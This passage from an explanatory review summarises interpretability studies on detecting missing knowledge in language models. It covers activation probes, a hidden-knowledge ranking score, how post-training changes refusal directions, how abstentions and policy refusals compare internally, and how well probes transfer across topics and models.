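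When the larger model had 30 billion parameters, a probe on the smaller model's activations predicted these labels with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.54 for the smaller model's entropy. But the test left out cases between the two classes. When those were included and the larger model had 65 billion parameters, accuracy fell from about 85% to about 75%.

The labels also limit what the probe can show about training coverage. If neither model has learned the Finnish score, both are uncertain, and the method wrongly classes the uncertainty as inherent. Models in the same family share their training data, so "missing knowledge" here mostly means something that the larger model learned from that data and the smaller one did not. The probe is therefore better at detecting facts that a model failed to learn well from its training data than facts that were missing from the data.

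In a second method, which needs no larger model, the researchers showed the model one of its own candidate tokens as a hint and then repeated the prompt. They expected the model to copy the hint more readily when it lacked knowledge than when the text was open-ended. This worked moderately well for LLaMA 7B (AUROC of about 0.7) but failed for the Pythia models. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on 5,000 examples made two Qwen3 models better at telling whether their uncertainty came from the question or from their own lack of knowledge.

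### Hidden knowledge

Behavioural tests show that models store facts they do not recall. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts in the activations. They asked three open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then gave every answer a score and calculated

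K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs),

where each pair consists of one right and one wrong answer, and a correct ranking gives the right one the higher score. *Hidden knowledge* is the amount by which K is higher when a probe on the activations supplies the scores than when the model's output probabilities do.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave one right answer and four wrong ones, and the researchers added another right one, which made eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, so its probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

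On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries. In these cases, the fact would look missing even to a user who asked the question hundreds of times.

Ranking a right answer first is easier than producing it, so a model with a high K may still be unable to give the answer unaided. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

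### What post-training changes

Ferrando and colleagues found their familiarity features in the base version of Gemma, before any post-training, and the same features affected refusals in the chat version. Post-training seems to have linked an existing familiarity signal to refusal.

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after post-training. To find where a model stores a fact, they copied activations from a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", into a false one about Seattle, and mapped where this changed the model's judgement of whether the statement was true. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps from before and after post-training had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. The direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones also changed little, but the direction associated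 with refusal changed considerably. They studied refusals of harmful requests, so the refusal result may not apply to "I don't know". Still, it is consistent with the large differences in refusal rates between chat models that probably had much the same pretraining.

### Whether kinds of refusal look different inside

Researchers could tell whether a refusal is related to missing knowledge if abstentions and policy refusals look different inside the model. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 213 sets of four similar prompts. Each set had one request about something fictional or unsupported, one that safety rules forbid, and an answerable version of each.

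In all six models, abstentions and policy refusals shifted the activations in similar directions. The similarity peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The two differed mainly in the later layers, where abstentions resembled text about uncertainty and policy refusals resembled text about safety. Probes trained on policy refusals identified abstentions with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on abstentions identified policy refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%.

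*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) also found a shared component, mainly in Qwen3-4B, and added a third cause of refusal, ambiguous questions. To test missing knowledge, Itai and colleagues replaced the names of real people, places and things in questions with invented names of the same type. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B. Similarities between the kinds were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The refusals fell into two groups, one involving safety and content rules and the other involving requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities.

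A detector that only identifies refusals therefore can't show why the model refused, but one that reads the later layers might. Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so their result covers clear cases. None of these studies tested a refusal whose cause is disputed, such as a Chinese model declining to discuss a little-known dissident.

### Using probes on other topics and models

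Probes often work on topics they were not trained on, but a change in the prompt's wording can make them less accurate. Brzezinka trained probes on one type of name and tested them on another, and the average AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 across models. The large drops involved cities, where the prompt used "what is" instead of "who is". When all the prompts used the same wording, probes trained on writers identified famous cities almost perfectly.

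Probes for uncertainty lost more. Ahdritz and colleagues trained theirs on Wikipedia and then tried them on other kinds of text.

| Text | AUROC, LLaMA 7B | AUROC, Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Computer code | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Moving a probe to another model is harder because its weights are fitted to one model's activations. Researchers normally have to train a new probe for each model, and the signal may be weaker in the new model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for individual units that respond to a single person or thing, and found clearer evidence of them in Qwen2.5-7B than in the other six models.

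Users of closed models cannot apply any of these methods, because developers do not release the activations that a probe needs. Lindsey and colleagues could study Haiku because they worked at Anthropic. A user could probe an open model on the same topic, but the result would describe only the open model's knowledge.

Outside researchers can't inspect the internals of a closed model, so the closest substitute is to ask the model whether it recognises a name. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna recognised nearly all the public figures in its sample, but also claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of invented names. The models were thus about five to seven times as likely to claim to recognise a public figure as an invented name. The test included no obscure real people, for whom the answer would be most useful.
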